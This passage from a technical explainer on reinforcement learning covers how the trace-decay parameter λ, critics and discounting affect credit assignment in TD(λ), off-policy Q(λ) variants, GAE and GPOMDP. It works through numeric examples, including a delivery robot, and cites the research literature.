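| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

After one phase, λ = 1 has the lowest error bound. After five phases it is λ = 0.8, and from ten onwards it is λ = 0. The old estimates are poor at first, so replacing them quickly helps. Later they are more accurate than a fresh sample. Kearns and Singh therefore recommend starting with a large λ and reducing it, and they predict from their bound that a good schedule will beat any fixed value.

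The error limit for λ = 1 is high after 100 phases because each phase discards the previous estimates, so the noise never averages out. More runs per phase would lower the limit. These are worst-case limits, and actual errors may be much smaller.

Kearns and Singh tested the pattern with k-step returns on a ring of five states, where two neighbouring states had rewards of +1 and −1. Learning was faster with larger k, but the final errors were also larger, and a decreasing schedule did better than any fixed k. But they worked out that schedule from learning curves already measured against the true values, which an agent facing a new task does not know.

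*Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (Daley, White and Machado, 2024) models the noise by assuming that every TD error has the same variance. If the errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the λ-return is 1/(1 − (γλ)²) times that of a single error. If they are perfectly correlated, the multiple is 1/(1 − γλ)², the square of the credit horizon. At γλ = 0.95 these multiples are about 10 and 400, so the same λ can be harmless in one task and make the return very noisy in another.

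In their model, a gradual fade also works better than a sharp cut-off. With no discounting, the λ-return at λ = 0.95 corrects the critic as fast as the 20-step return does, and it has about half the variance if the errors are uncorrelated. Daley and colleagues acknowledge that longer returns are not always noisier. If every reward is zero and the critic starts with random values, the Monte Carlo return has no variance, while the one-step return is noisy because it depends on the critic.

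### Choosing a value

The designer can start by measuring how many steps pass between an action and its effect on reward. Schulman and colleagues define a response function that gives, for each later step, the expected reward given the state and action minus the expected reward given the state alone. With a simulator, the designer can restart from the same state many times, force different actions and see at which step the average rewards begin to differ.

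Suppose a warehouse robot makes ten decisions a second, and its choice of aisle affects its reward about six seconds, or 60 steps, later. For credit to halve over 60 steps, γλ has to be 0.5^(1/60), or 0.9885. If γ is 0.995, λ should be 0.9885/0.995, or 0.9935. The common setting of λ = 0.95 would leave 3 per cent of the credit after 60 steps.

If γ were 0.98, the same calculation would give a λ above 1, which is not allowed. The objective itself would halve the reward's value for every 34 steps of delay, so the designer should check whether that γ suits the robot's purpose before adjusting the trace.

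A half-life equal to the full delay is a cautious choice that suits an inaccurate critic. Schulman and colleagues point out that with a perfect critic, an action's whole effect appears in the next TD error. A robot whose critic quickly learns that one aisle is blocked can use a much shorter trace, so the designer should test shorter ones too.

Evenly spaced values of λ make a poor test because going from 0 to 0.9 extends the horizon only from 1 step to 10, even without discounting. Halving 1 − λ each time (0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and so on) is better because it doubles the undiscounted horizon at each setting. The extremes, 0 and 1, are also worth including.

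Each λ needs its own range of step sizes. Singh and Dayan (1996), in *Analytical Mean Squared Error Curves in Temporal Difference Learning*, calculated exact bias and variance curves for several chains and found that learning was sensitive to both λ and the step size. With accumulating traces, updates also overshoot more easily as γλ rises, because a state's trace can grow to 1/(1 − γλ), which is 5 when γλ is 0.8 and 100 when it is 0.99. A designer who tested only one step size could wrongly blame the longer trace for errors caused by the step size.

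If γ can also be tuned, its best value can depend on λ. *MemQ* (2026) applies Q-learning to agents that build up a memory as they work. On a set of coding problems with γ = 0.9, training performance late in the run fell markedly when λ was 0.95, but not when λ was 0.3.

### When the time step changes

Since γ and λ apply once per step, changing how often the agent acts changes how far back credit reaches in real time. With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 and a decision every 16 milliseconds, the half-life is 11.3 steps, or 181 milliseconds. With a decision every 64 milliseconds, the same 11.3 steps last 723 milliseconds. To keep the timing constant, the designer can raise both parameters to the power of the new step length divided by the old one. Here the exponent is 4, which gives γ = 0.961 and λ = 0.815 and restores the 181-millisecond half-life.

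In *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2023) tried this rule on a simulated reaching task with PPO, a widely used algorithm for training policies. It helped when the steps became longer but hurt when they became shorter. They suggest that shorter steps put more samples into each estimate and so may raise its variance. Their final rule rescales γ and λ only for longer steps. At 4 milliseconds per step, the unscaled values give a half-life of just 45 milliseconds, yet the agent learned better with them than with the rescaled values.

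Farrahi and Mahmood could leave γ unchanged because they judged the agent by its undiscounted return and used γ only to help it learn. If γ is part of the specified objective, keeping it fixed when the time step changes alters the task. At γ = 0.99, a reward one second away keeps 53 per cent of its value with 16-millisecond steps and 8 per cent with 4-millisecond steps. A designer whose objective includes γ should therefore always rescale it with the time step and use the one-sided rule only for λ.

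### Letting λ vary by state

A critic may be accurate in some states and poor in others, which makes any single λ a compromise. White and White (2016), in *A Greedy Approach to Adapting the Trace Parameter for Temporal Difference Learning*, calculate a separate λ for each state. The target for the next state is a mixture, with weight 1 − λ on the critic's estimate and λ on the actual return. Its squared bias is (1 − λ)² times the critic's squared error, and its variance is λ² times the variance of the return. The sum is smallest when:

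λ = squared error / (squared error + variance)

If the critic's error is 2 and the return has a variance of 1, λ is 0.8. When the error falls to 0.5, λ falls to 0.2.

The error and the variance are both unknown to the agent, so White and White's algorithm, λ-greedy, learns two further sets of weights, one to predict the return and one to predict its square. Each set needs its own trace. The first set predicts the same quantity the critic is meant to learn, but White and White argue that a rough prediction is good enough for choosing λ. Their formula also assumes that the agent will use λ = 1 at every later step, which overestimates the future noise and often makes the chosen λ too small.

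They tested λ-greedy on rings of 10, 25 and 50 states, against 11 fixed values of λ and two schedules that reduced it over time. A version given the exact error and variance consistently did best. The version that had to learn them usually did worse but performed reasonably well across settings, while each fixed value did well in some and badly in others. When every state had its own estimate, λ fell to about 0 everywhere as the critic improved. When two states shared an estimate, λ stayed higher there, so the agent kept relying on actual rewards where its critic could not be accurate.

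Some researchers adapt γ instead, which, unlike adapting λ, changes the agent's objective. *AdaGamma* (2026) learns a separate discount factor for each state and needs an extra training objective to stop the learned discounts from degenerating. It improved the balance between reward and cost in tasks with safety constraints.

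## Checking which values the agent settles on

On the 101-state chain, λ changed how many episodes the agent needed to learn the first state's value, but not the value itself. This holds when the critic has a separate estimate for every state and learns from the policy it is evaluating. λ can change the learned values and which outcome the agent ranks first when states share parameters, when different situations look the same to the agent, or when the data come from another policy.

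### One estimate per state

A state's true value equals the average reward on the next step plus γ times the average true value of the state that follows. So if every estimate is correct, the TD error in each state averages zero over many visits, though a single error can still be large, as when the robot finds that the customer is out.

TD(λ) changes each estimate by a weighted sum of the current TD error and later ones. When the estimates equal the true values, each of these errors averages zero, so the sum does too, whatever the weights. The updates therefore leave the true values unchanged on average, which makes them a fixed point. λ affects only the weights, so it cannot move this fixed point.

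Daley and colleagues write the target for the general case with a weight hᵢ on the TD error that arrives i steps later:

target for V(S₀) = V(S₀) + h₀δ₀ + γh₁δ₁ + γ²h₂δ₂ + …

In TD(λ), hᵢ is λⁱ. For an n-step return, hᵢ is 1 for the first n errors and 0 afterwards. They also prove the converse, that any target that adds up future rewards and estimates with fixed weights can take this form if its fixed point is the true value function.

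The faulty rule that sent the robot to the chute cannot, because it leaves out the critic's estimates. The λ-return shrinks rewards in the same way, but it also includes a share of the critic's estimate at every step:

λ-return = [r₀ + γ(1 − λ)V(S₁)] + γλ[r₁ + γ(1 − λ)V(S₂)] + …

For the trip to the door, with γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.9, the rewards contribute 7.310, as under the faulty rule. If the critic is accurate, its estimate for the corridor adds 0.095 × 9.5, or 0.903, and its estimate for the lobby adds 0.855 × 0.095 × 10, or 0.812. The total is 9.025, the true value. At any λ, an accurate critic's estimates exactly offset the reduction in the rewards' contribution.

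### Weights that rise with delay

The agent also has to reach the fixed point. Moving every estimate to its n-step target shrinks the largest error in the table, on average, to at most γⁿ of its former size, as in Kearns and Singh's analysis. A weighted average of n-step returns also shrinks this error, as long as none of the weights is negative.

The weight on the n-step return is hₙ₋₁ − hₙ, the drop from one TD-error weight to the next. If the weights never rise with delay, no drop is negative. Daley and colleagues conclude that every such scheme, including exponential decay, converges to the true values under the usual conditions that the agent keeps visiting every state and reduces its step size at a suitable rate. They also tested weights that fall in steps, every three or five errors, on a 19-state random walk. These weights matched the lowest error of exponential decay and did better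 at large step sizes.

If the weights do rise, learning can fail even with only two states and no rewards, as in Daley and colleagues' counterexample. Both true values are 0 because there are no rewards. At each step the agent stays where it is with probability 0.4 and switches with probability 0.6, and γ is 0.9. The learner ignores the immediate TD error and corrects each state's value estimate with the error from one step later.

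Suppose the estimates start at 1 and −1. When the agent leaves the first state, the average TD error is 0.9 × (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1) − 1 = −1.18, which would correctly lower that state's estimate. When it leaves the second state, the average error is +1.18. But the delayed rule updates the first state with the next error, which comes from the second state 60 per cent of the time. The average correction is therefore 0.9 × (0.6 × 1.18 − 0.4 × 1.18), or +0.21, so a full update raises the first estimate to 1.21 and lowers the second to −1.21. After 50 such updates, they are at about ±15,000. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Without the delay, one-step TD would take the first estimate from 1 to −0.18 in one full update.

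The true values are still a fixed point of the delayed rule. If both estimates were exactly 0, they would stay there, but the agent moves away from any starting point where the two estimates differ.

The weights can rise slightly from one error to the next without breaking the convergence guarantee. Suppose only two errors count, and the immediate one has a weight of 1. Daley and colleagues' formula for the worst-case change in the largest error shows that, at γ = 0.9, the second weight can be up to 11 per cent higher before the guarantee fails. Klopf's original curve, which starts at zero and peaks later, rises far more than that. It might suit a task with a known delay between action and effect, but combining it with TD errors puts convergence at risk.

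### When states share parameters

A critic with fewer parameters than states usually cannot represent the true values exactly. In that case, it cannot make the average TD error zero in every state, so it has to trade errors in some states against errors in others, and λ influences that trade-off.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, studied critics that are weighted sums of fixed features, learning from one endless run of the policy. They proved that TD(λ) converges for every λ from 0 to 1. If the critic can represent the true values, it reaches them at any λ. Otherwise its final error has a limit:

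final error ≤ (1 − γλ)/(1 − γ) × smallest error the critic could have

Both errors are root-mean-square averages that count each state as often as the policy visits it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) derives this kind of bound from a factor that appeared in Kearns and Singh's analysis. The critic's λ-return targets retain at most a fraction γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ) of its own error. The critic then fits those targets as closely as it can. Its final error is therefore at most the smallest possible error plus that fraction of the final error, and solving this inequality for the final error gives the bound.

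| λ | Limit on final error, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times the smallest possible | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 20.8 |
| 0.95 | 1.45 | 5.95 |
| 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 0.99, a critic that could come within 0.1 of the true values might, in the worst case, end up 10 away at λ = 0 but only about 0.6 away at λ = 0.95. *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations* (2020) derives problem-specific error factors that are as large as the general factor only in the worst case. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy asked whether it ever makes sense to set λ below 1, given their bound, and noted that many experiments had found faster learning at lower values.

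The effect of λ can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Bertsekas (1995), in *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning*, used a chain in which the agent always moves from state i to state i − 1 and stops at 0. There is no discounting, and the critic has a single parameter w, with V(i) = i × w. In one version with 50 states, every move pays 1 except the move out of state 50, which costs 49. (Bertsekas treats the numbers as costs, but the arithmetic is the same.) State 49 is worth 49, state 1 is worth 1 and state 50 is worth 0. Bertsekas's formula for the final w gives these values:

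| λ | Final w | Estimate for state 1 | Estimate for state 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −47.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 29.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 42.9 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 46.1 |
| True value | | 1 | 49 |

With λ = 1, the critic fits a straight line to the full returns, and only its estimate for state 50 is badly wrong. With λ = 0, each update uses a single move. Neighbouring estimates always differ by w, so the TD error on leaving a state is the reward for that move minus w. Forty-nine of the moves pull w towards 1, and the other pulls it towards −49. The update multiplies each pull by the state's number, which gives the −49 move the greatest weight, and w ends up negative.

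For any λ below about 0.49, an agent that used these estimates to choose between starting in state 1 and state 49 would choose state 1. It would collect 1 instead of 49, and more episodes would not change its choice. With γ = 1, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's factor is infinite for every λ below 1, so it does not limit the error here.

Raising λ to 1 does not always correct the ranking. Weaver and Baxter (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, point out that an agent needs to rank its states correctly, while TD(1) minimises the squared error of their estimated values. If two states are worth 10 and 5, estimates of 7 and 8 have a smaller squared error than estimates of 15 and 0, but they lead the agent to choose the worse state, while 15 and 0 lead it to the better one.

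Their smallest example has two states, A and B, and a critic with V(A) = 2w and V(B) = w. Under the best policy, with γ = 0.5, A is worth 0.64 and B is worth 1.44. TD(1) settles at w = 0.88, which values A at 1.76 and B at 0.88. Solving the same example for λ = 0 gives w = 0.73 and the same wrong order. Only a negative w would rank B first, but it would make both estimates negative when the true values are positive. The designer has to change the features, because neither extreme of λ corrects the order.

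Weaver and Baxter found a similar conflict in backgammon. They trained a small network with λ = 0 on games played by its starting version, and tested it against a standard opponent. The network's win rate fell from 46 to 30 per cent, and during part of that decline the error in its estimates halved. In ordinary self-play training, the win rates of about half the networks dipped in this way before recovering, and the dip was smaller with larger λ or smaller step sizes.

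If the agent also updates its policy from these estimates, the errors can make it abandon a good policy. According to *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation* (2020), Pendrith and McGarity showed in 1998 that the best policy an agent can represent is always a fixed point when the agent learns from full returns, but not always when it uses TD(λ). The 2020 paper adds that even with full returns, an agent that alternates between fitting a critic and acting on it can converge to a poor policy.

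Neural networks are not even guaranteed to converge. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy describe a nonlinear critic that diverges under one-step TD, although they call it somewhat contrived. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* concludes that, for networks as for linear critics, the choice of λ changes which estimates minimise the training objective when the critic cannot represent the true values.

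### When two situations look alike

An agent with a separate table entry for each observation can still be unable to tell some situations apart. Suppose it chooses between two actions, L and R, with no discounting. L gives no immediate reward and leads to an observation C, followed by a reward of 2. R gives an immediate reward of 0.6 and leads to the same observation C, followed by a reward of 1. L is better, with a total reward of 2 against 1.6.

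The critic has one estimate for C, which averages over both routes. The λ-return puts a weight of 1 − λ on that estimate and λ on the actual final reward:

λ-return for L = 0 + (1 − λ)V(C) + 2λ

λ-return for R = 0.6 + (1 − λ)V(C) + λ

V(C) cancels when we subtract, which leaves λ − 0.6. The agent therefore prefers R whenever λ is below 0.6. If it tries each action half the time, V(C) settles at 1.5 and the estimates are as follows:

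| λ | Estimate for L | Estimate for R | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.10 | R |
| 0.3 | 1.65 | 1.95 | R |
| 0.6 | 1.80 | 1.80 | neither |
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 1.65 | L |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.60 | L |

More training does not help at low λ, because 1.5 is the correct average for C. Changing how often the agent picks each action does not help either, because V(C) cancels out whatever its value. The agent learns to favour the worse outcome even though the rewards are exactly as the designer wrote them.

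A longer delay makes the problem worse. If the agent passes through k observations that are the same on both routes, only the full return contains the difference in the final reward, and its weight is λᵏ. The agent then prefers L only if λᵏ is above 0.6. With 20 such steps, λ must be above 0.975, and L looks worse by 0.24 at the common setting of 0.95. λ acts as a second discount, like the extra factor in the robot's faulty rule, but it applies only to differences in reward between routes that the critic cannot tell apart. A reward that both routes share would keep its full weight, because the critic's estimates include it.

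*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) derives the fixed point for the general case. The formula amounts to a mixture of two models of the world. In the first, which has weight λ, the true situation carries over from one step to the next. In the second, which has weight 1 − λ, the situation is redrawn at random from all those that produce the same observation. At λ = 0, the agent's values describe a world in which reaching C through L does not affect what follows C.

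Allen and colleagues use the example of a T-shaped maze, where the agent sees a blue or red square at the start, walks down a corridor whose squares all look the same, and has to turn up or down at the end depending on the colour. In the λ = 0 model, turning up reaches the goal half the time whatever the first colour was. They prove that when observations identify the state, every λ gives the same values, so a designer can look for differences between states that the observations hide by comparing the values learned at two settings of λ.

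Memory can remove the cause of the problem. If the agent in the first example remembers whether it took L or R, its critic can keep two estimates for C, which settle at 2 and 1. L is then worth 2 and R is worth 1.6 at every λ.

In practice, an agent may not learn the best policy available to it. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) analysed an agent that observes and pushes one variable while a second, hidden variable also pushes it. The agent's cost grows with the square of the observed variable and of its own push. It pushes back in proportion to what it observes, and the gain is the constant of proportion. The best gain is 1.649, which gives a cost only 10.4 per cent above that of the ideal controller. For an agent whose critic uses one-step TD, the average policy update reaches zero only at a gain of 24.79, where the cost is 35 per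 cent above the best available.

The critic in this problem could represent the true values exactly, but it greatly exaggerates how quickly cost rises with the observed variable. The hidden variable keeps replacing the movement that the agent's pushes remove, so large values of the observed variable seem to persist, and the critic cannot attribute this to a variable it doesn't observe. At the best gain, the curvature of its estimate is 15 times too large (16.7 instead of 1.11), which makes stronger pushes look worthwhile. Gözel started six simulated agents at the best gain, and all of them moved away from it, with their gains averaging 4.82 after 1.2 million steps. In Gözel's experiments with neural networks, giving the agent memory made no difference, but having it look further ahead before relying on the critic did. Gözel does not conclude that memory is useless in general.

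### Learning from another policy's data

An agent often collects data with one policy to learn about another, as Q-learning does whenever it explores. Streaming Q-learning agents reset their traces to 0 at every exploratory action, a rule from Watkins's Q(λ) of 1989.

Peng's Q(λ) never cuts the trace, so it can also pass back credit for rewards that the evaluated policy would never have earned. Daley proposed a compromise called Gated Q(λ) in *Gated Q-learning* (July 2026). It multiplies the trace by an extra factor χ, between 0 and 1, at each exploratory action. Setting χ to 0 gives Watkins's method and setting it to 1 gives Peng's.

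These methods settle on different values. Daley proves that the average update of each has a single fixed point, which is the true value function of a mixed policy. The mixed policy takes each exploratory action with the probability that the agent took it while collecting data, multiplied by the λ for that action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value. Watkins's method sets that λ to 0, so its mixed policy never explores and its fixed point is the value function of the best policy. Under Peng's method, the mixed policy explores λ times as often as the agent did. The proof doesn't cover the noisy online algorithm, which Daley leaves to later work.

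The difference can make the delivery robot prefer the chute again. Suppose that during training it tries the wrong lobby door one time in five, which ends the job with no reward. If it always chose the right door, the value of carrying from the storeroom would be 9.025. Under Peng's method, the wrong door has an effective probability of 0.2λ, which lowers that value to 9.025 × (1 − 0.2λ). This is less than the chute's 8.5 when λ exceeds about 0.29.

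| Method, with λ = 0.9 | Extra factor on the trace after an exploratory action | Learned value of carrying | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watkins's Q(λ) | 0 | 9.03 | door |
| Gated Q(λ), χ = 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.54 | door |
| Gated Q(λ), χ = 0.45 | 0.45 | 8.29 | chute |
| Peng's Q(λ) | 1 | 7.40 | chute |

A long trace causes the distortion here, whereas a short one caused it in the example with L and R. Peng's figure is accurate if the robot will keep trying the wrong door, but too low if it will stop exploring after training. If the robot gradually explores less, the mixed policy approaches the best one and the error disappears, provided the robot still tries carrying often enough to revise its estimate.

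Retrace, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies to policies that choose among actions at random. At each action, it multiplies the trace by γλ and by the ratio of the action's probability under the policy being evaluated to its probability under the policy that collected the data, with the ratio capped at 1. If the evaluated policy takes an action 10 per cent of the time and the data-collecting policy took it 50 per cent of the time, the trace keeps a fifth of its strength before the γλ decay.

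Daley and colleagues extend their result on non-rising weights to this setting. The learner converges to the evaluated policy's true values if, from one step to the next, the weight on the TD errors is never multiplied by more than the ratio for the action in between. Retrace's cap ensures this, so with a separate estimate for each state-action pair, λ again affects only the speed and noise of learning. But Q-learning evaluates a policy that never takes an exploratory action, so the ratio for such an action is 0 and Retrace cuts the trace, as Watkins's method does.

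Cutting traces slows learning, and Daley measured the slowdown on the 19-state random walk. The agent moved left or right at random for 500 steps, with a reward of −1 at one end and +1 at the other, and γ = 0.99. Daley tried 9,261 combinations of step size, λ and χ, with 300 runs of each, and scored each combination by how quickly the estimates approached the best policy's values.

Gated Q(λ) learned significantly faster than either older method. Its best settings were λ = 1 and χ = 0.45, and any χ from 0.2 to 0.6 worked well. Peng's method did best with λ = 0.7, since longer traces added too much bias, and Watkins's did best with λ = 0.95. Daley deliberately kept the runs short and notes that longer ones would favour Watkins's method, the only one of the three without a lasting error. The experiment did not include Retrace, and because it used a table of values, it does not show how the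 methods compare in large networks.

When states share parameters and the data come from another policy, the value estimates may also never settle. Suppose V(A) = w and V(B) = 2w, there are no rewards, and the data contain only moves from A to B. With γ = 0.99, the one-step error is 0.99 × 2w − w, or 0.98w. If w starts above 0, every update raises it, although both true values are 0. Data from the policy itself would also include what happens after B, and those updates would pull w back down. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that for any mix of states other than the one the policy itself visits, there is a problem and a linear critic for which one-step TD diverges.

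## Training a policy with decayed credit

The agents in the previous section learned values and then picked the action with the highest estimate. A policy gradient method directly adjusts the parameters that determine the policy's probabilities, such as the weights of a neural network. Each update moves those parameters in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. The agent still has to determine how much credit each earlier action gets for a delayed reward, often using a critic and a trace decay.

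### The policy gradient

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. It picks the first with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the policy's only parameter, and otherwise picks the second. If the actions earn rewards R₁ and R₂, the derivative of the expected return with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂). Calculating this derivative requires both rewards, but the agent receives only the reward for the action it takes.

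Baxter and Bartlett (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, describe a solution that dates from the 1960s. Write π(a) for the probability of action a and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(a) gives:

∇(expected return) = Σ R(a) × ∇π(a) = Σ π(a) × [R(a) × ∇π(a)/π(a)]

The right-hand side is an average over the actions the agent takes, so the bracketed term for one such action is an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The ratio ∇π(a)/π(a) is the gradient of log π(a). In the example, it is 1 − p for the first action and −p for the second.

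A longer episode has one such term for each action. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so REINFORCE, the algorithm Williams published in 1992, multiplies each term by the later rewards only. The agent can also subtract a number from those rewards, as long as the number depends only on the state. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) shows that this leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their gradients therefore add up to 0. Subtracting the state's value, the usual choice, turns the return into an estimate of the action's advantage. Actions that turn out better than the policy's average then become more likely, and the others less likely.

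### Generalized advantage estimation

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method Schulman and colleagues used for their walking robot, estimates the advantage as the λ-return minus the critic's estimate for the current state. TD(λ) corrects its critic by the same quantity, which is a decaying sum of TD errors:

GAE = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

In a policy update, this sum multiplies the gradient of the action's log probability. Writing gₜ for that gradient at step t, the update for a three-step episode is:

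g₀(δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂) + g₁(δ₁ + γλδ₂) + g₂δ₂

Each action looks forward to the errors that follow it. Grouping the same six terms by error gives:

δ₀g₀ + δ₁(g₁ + γλg₀) + δ₂(g₂ + γλg₁ + (γλ)²g₀)

Each bracket is now an eligibility trace of past action gradients. The agent can update this trace with z ← γλz + gₜ and change the policy in proportion to δz. In *GRPO-λ*, Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) state the identity for episodes of any length and use it to train language models. As with TD(λ), the two forms match exactly if the policy and critic stay fixed until the episode ends.

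### What the critic puts back

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, which ends the episode, or wait and receive 2 after 20 steps. With γ = 1, waiting is worth twice as much. Let λ be 0.95, and suppose the agent currently picks each option half the time.

An exact critic assigns a value of 1.5 to the starting state and 2 to every waiting state. Taking the immediate reward produces an error of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Waiting produces a first error of 0 + 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and every later error is 0, even when the delayed reward arrives, because the critic's estimate already includes it. At any λ, the advantage is therefore −0.5 for taking the immediate reward and 0.5 for waiting, so the agent learns to wait.

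The same holds when outcomes are random, because an exact critic's later TD errors average to zero whatever the agent did first. So λ changes the variance of the update but not its expected value. In *A General Perspective on Objectives of Reinforcement Learning*, Yang (2023) makes a related point by rewriting the discounted objective itself as a sum of TD errors weighted by powers of γλ. With a suitable weighting of the states, this sum is the same for every λ.

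Suppose each of the 20 later steps also gives a random reward of +1 or −1. The average advantage of waiting is still 0.5, but the standard deviation of its estimate rises from 0 at λ = 0 to 2.8 at λ = 0.95 and 4.5 at λ = 1.

Without a critic the result is different. If V is fixed at zero, each TD error is just the reward, and GAE becomes:

r₀ + γλr₁ + (γλ)²r₂ + …

These are the original rewards discounted by γλ instead of γ, so λ acts as a second, undeclared discount. Taking the smaller reward now still counts as 1, but waiting for the larger one counts as 2 × 0.95²⁰, or 0.72. With a step size of 1 and no critic, the average update lowers the chance of waiting from 50 per cent to below 10 per cent within about 47 updates, and more training lowers it further. With the exact critic, the chance rises above 90 per cent in 13 updates.

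The rule that sent the delivery robot to the chute had this flaw, with γλ = 0.855. Subtracting a baseline does not correct it. If the baseline is the average of the two decayed returns, 0.86, taking the reward gets 0.14 and waiting gets −0.14, so the ranking is still wrong. Without a critic, λ has to exceed 0.966 for the later reward to count as more than 1.

Most critics are neither exact nor absent. Suppose the critic gives every waiting state the same estimate, v. The credit for waiting, before subtracting the estimate for the starting state, is then (1 − λ²⁰)v + 2λ²⁰:

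| Critic's estimate for the waiting states | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.64 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.23 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 2 (exact) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The agent learns to wait wherever the credit is above 1. At λ = 0.95, this requires the critic's estimate to exceed only 0.44, less than a quarter of the true value. At λ = 1, the critic's errors cancel, which is why Schulman and colleagues call that setting unbiased for the γ-discounted update regardless of the critic's accuracy.

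Overestimates can also mislead the agent. If the reward for waiting were 0.5 but the critic still valued waiting at 2, waiting would get credit of 1.46 at λ = 0.95, and the agent would learn to wait for the smaller reward. The critic also has to use the same γ as the update. A critic trained with γ = 0.9 would value the first waiting state at 0.27, which would cut the credit for waiting from 2 to 1.19.

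If a critic starts at zero but learns quickly, it moves down the rows of the table and the early bias disappears. But the policy is changing at the same time. If the agent almost stops waiting before the critic has improved, the critic gets few examples of the later reward to learn from.

Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance, because extra data average out noise but do not remove bias. They add that training with biased updates can settle on a policy that is not even a local optimum. They found that λ = 0 gave excessive bias and poor performance. When they trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart with γ = 0.99, it improved fastest with λ between 0.92 and 0.98. When they trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand up, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 gave roughly the same results, and using a critic always helped.

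They also update the policy before the critic. If the critic were updated first and fitted the latest batch so closely that every TD error fell to zero, the policy update would also be zero, however good or bad the actions had been.

### A decaying trace without a critic

Baxter and Bartlett (2025) deliberately use a decaying trace without a critic in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, a conference paper from 2000. Their algorithm, GPOMDP, aims to maximize the average reward per step in tasks that never end and in which the agent may see only part of the state.

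In an endless task, a trace that never decayed would keep accumulating gradients. Some earlier methods reset it whenever the agent returned to a chosen state. But such returns can be rare, and an agent that sees only part of the state may not recognise them. Other methods kept only the last n gradients, which takes n times as much memory. GPOMDP instead multiplies the trace by a number β, between 0 and 1, at each step:

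z ← βz + gₜ

The method multiplies each reward by the trace and averages the products over the run. β is the trace's decay factor and is equivalent to γλ in GAE with a critic fixed at zero.

Baxter and Bartlett find the bias by splitting the exact gradient into two parts. GPOMDP estimates the first, which measures how a change in the policy affects the next state and the β-discounted rewards that follow. It omits the second, which measures how the policy change affects how often the agent visits each state. The second part is multiplied by 1 − β and vanishes as β approaches 1.

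The size of the bias depends on the environment's mixing time, τ, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect where the agent is likely to be. Formally, τ is the first step at which the state probabilities from any two starting states differ by a total of at most 1/e, or about 0.37. Baxter and Bartlett prove that:

bias ≤ C × τ × (1 − β)

C is a constant that does not depend on β. The number of steps needed for a given precision grows as τ/(1 − β)². *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011), a companion paper, likewise gives the variance as proportional to 1/(1 − β)². Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore cuts the limit on the bias to a tenth but requires a run about 100 times as long. The designer seldom knows τ, and Baxter and Bartlett present the result mainly to explain β's role.

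They tested the algorithm on a task with three states, one of which gives a reward of 1. From any state, one action leads to the rewarded state with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Almost all of an action's effect on reward therefore comes on the next step, and the agent learned a nearly optimal policy with β = 0. With the paper's features, a linear critic trained by TD(1) on the optimal policy leads to a worse policy, as in Weaver and Baxter's two-state example.

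A longer delay requires a larger decay factor β. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 later, and the choice comes up every 21 steps whichever it picks. With β = 0.95, GPOMDP favours the reward of 1, although always waiting would double the average reward. For GPOMDP to favour the reward of 2, β has to exceed 0.966, as before.

The error comes from the estimate, because discounting does not change the ranking of policies in this setting. If we average the β-discounted return over the states a policy visits, we get its average reward divided by 1 − β, so the policy with the highest average reward also has the highest discounted return on this measure. This does not hold for episodic tasks, where the designer usually measures the discounted return from the start of the episode.

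### An update that matches no objective

Even with an exact critic, the usual policy update may not follow the specified objective. The gradient of the discounted return from the start of an episode is the average of:

Σ γᵗ × gₜ × Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) is the expected discounted return after taking action Aₜ in state Sₜ. The discount factor inside Q shrinks each reward according to how long after the action it arrives. The factor γᵗ outside Q also shrinks the whole term according to how late in the episode the action occurs.

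Most implementations leave out the outer factor. With γ = 0.99, it would give an action at step 500 less than 1 per cent of the weight of the first action, so the agent would learn very slowly how to behave late in an episode.

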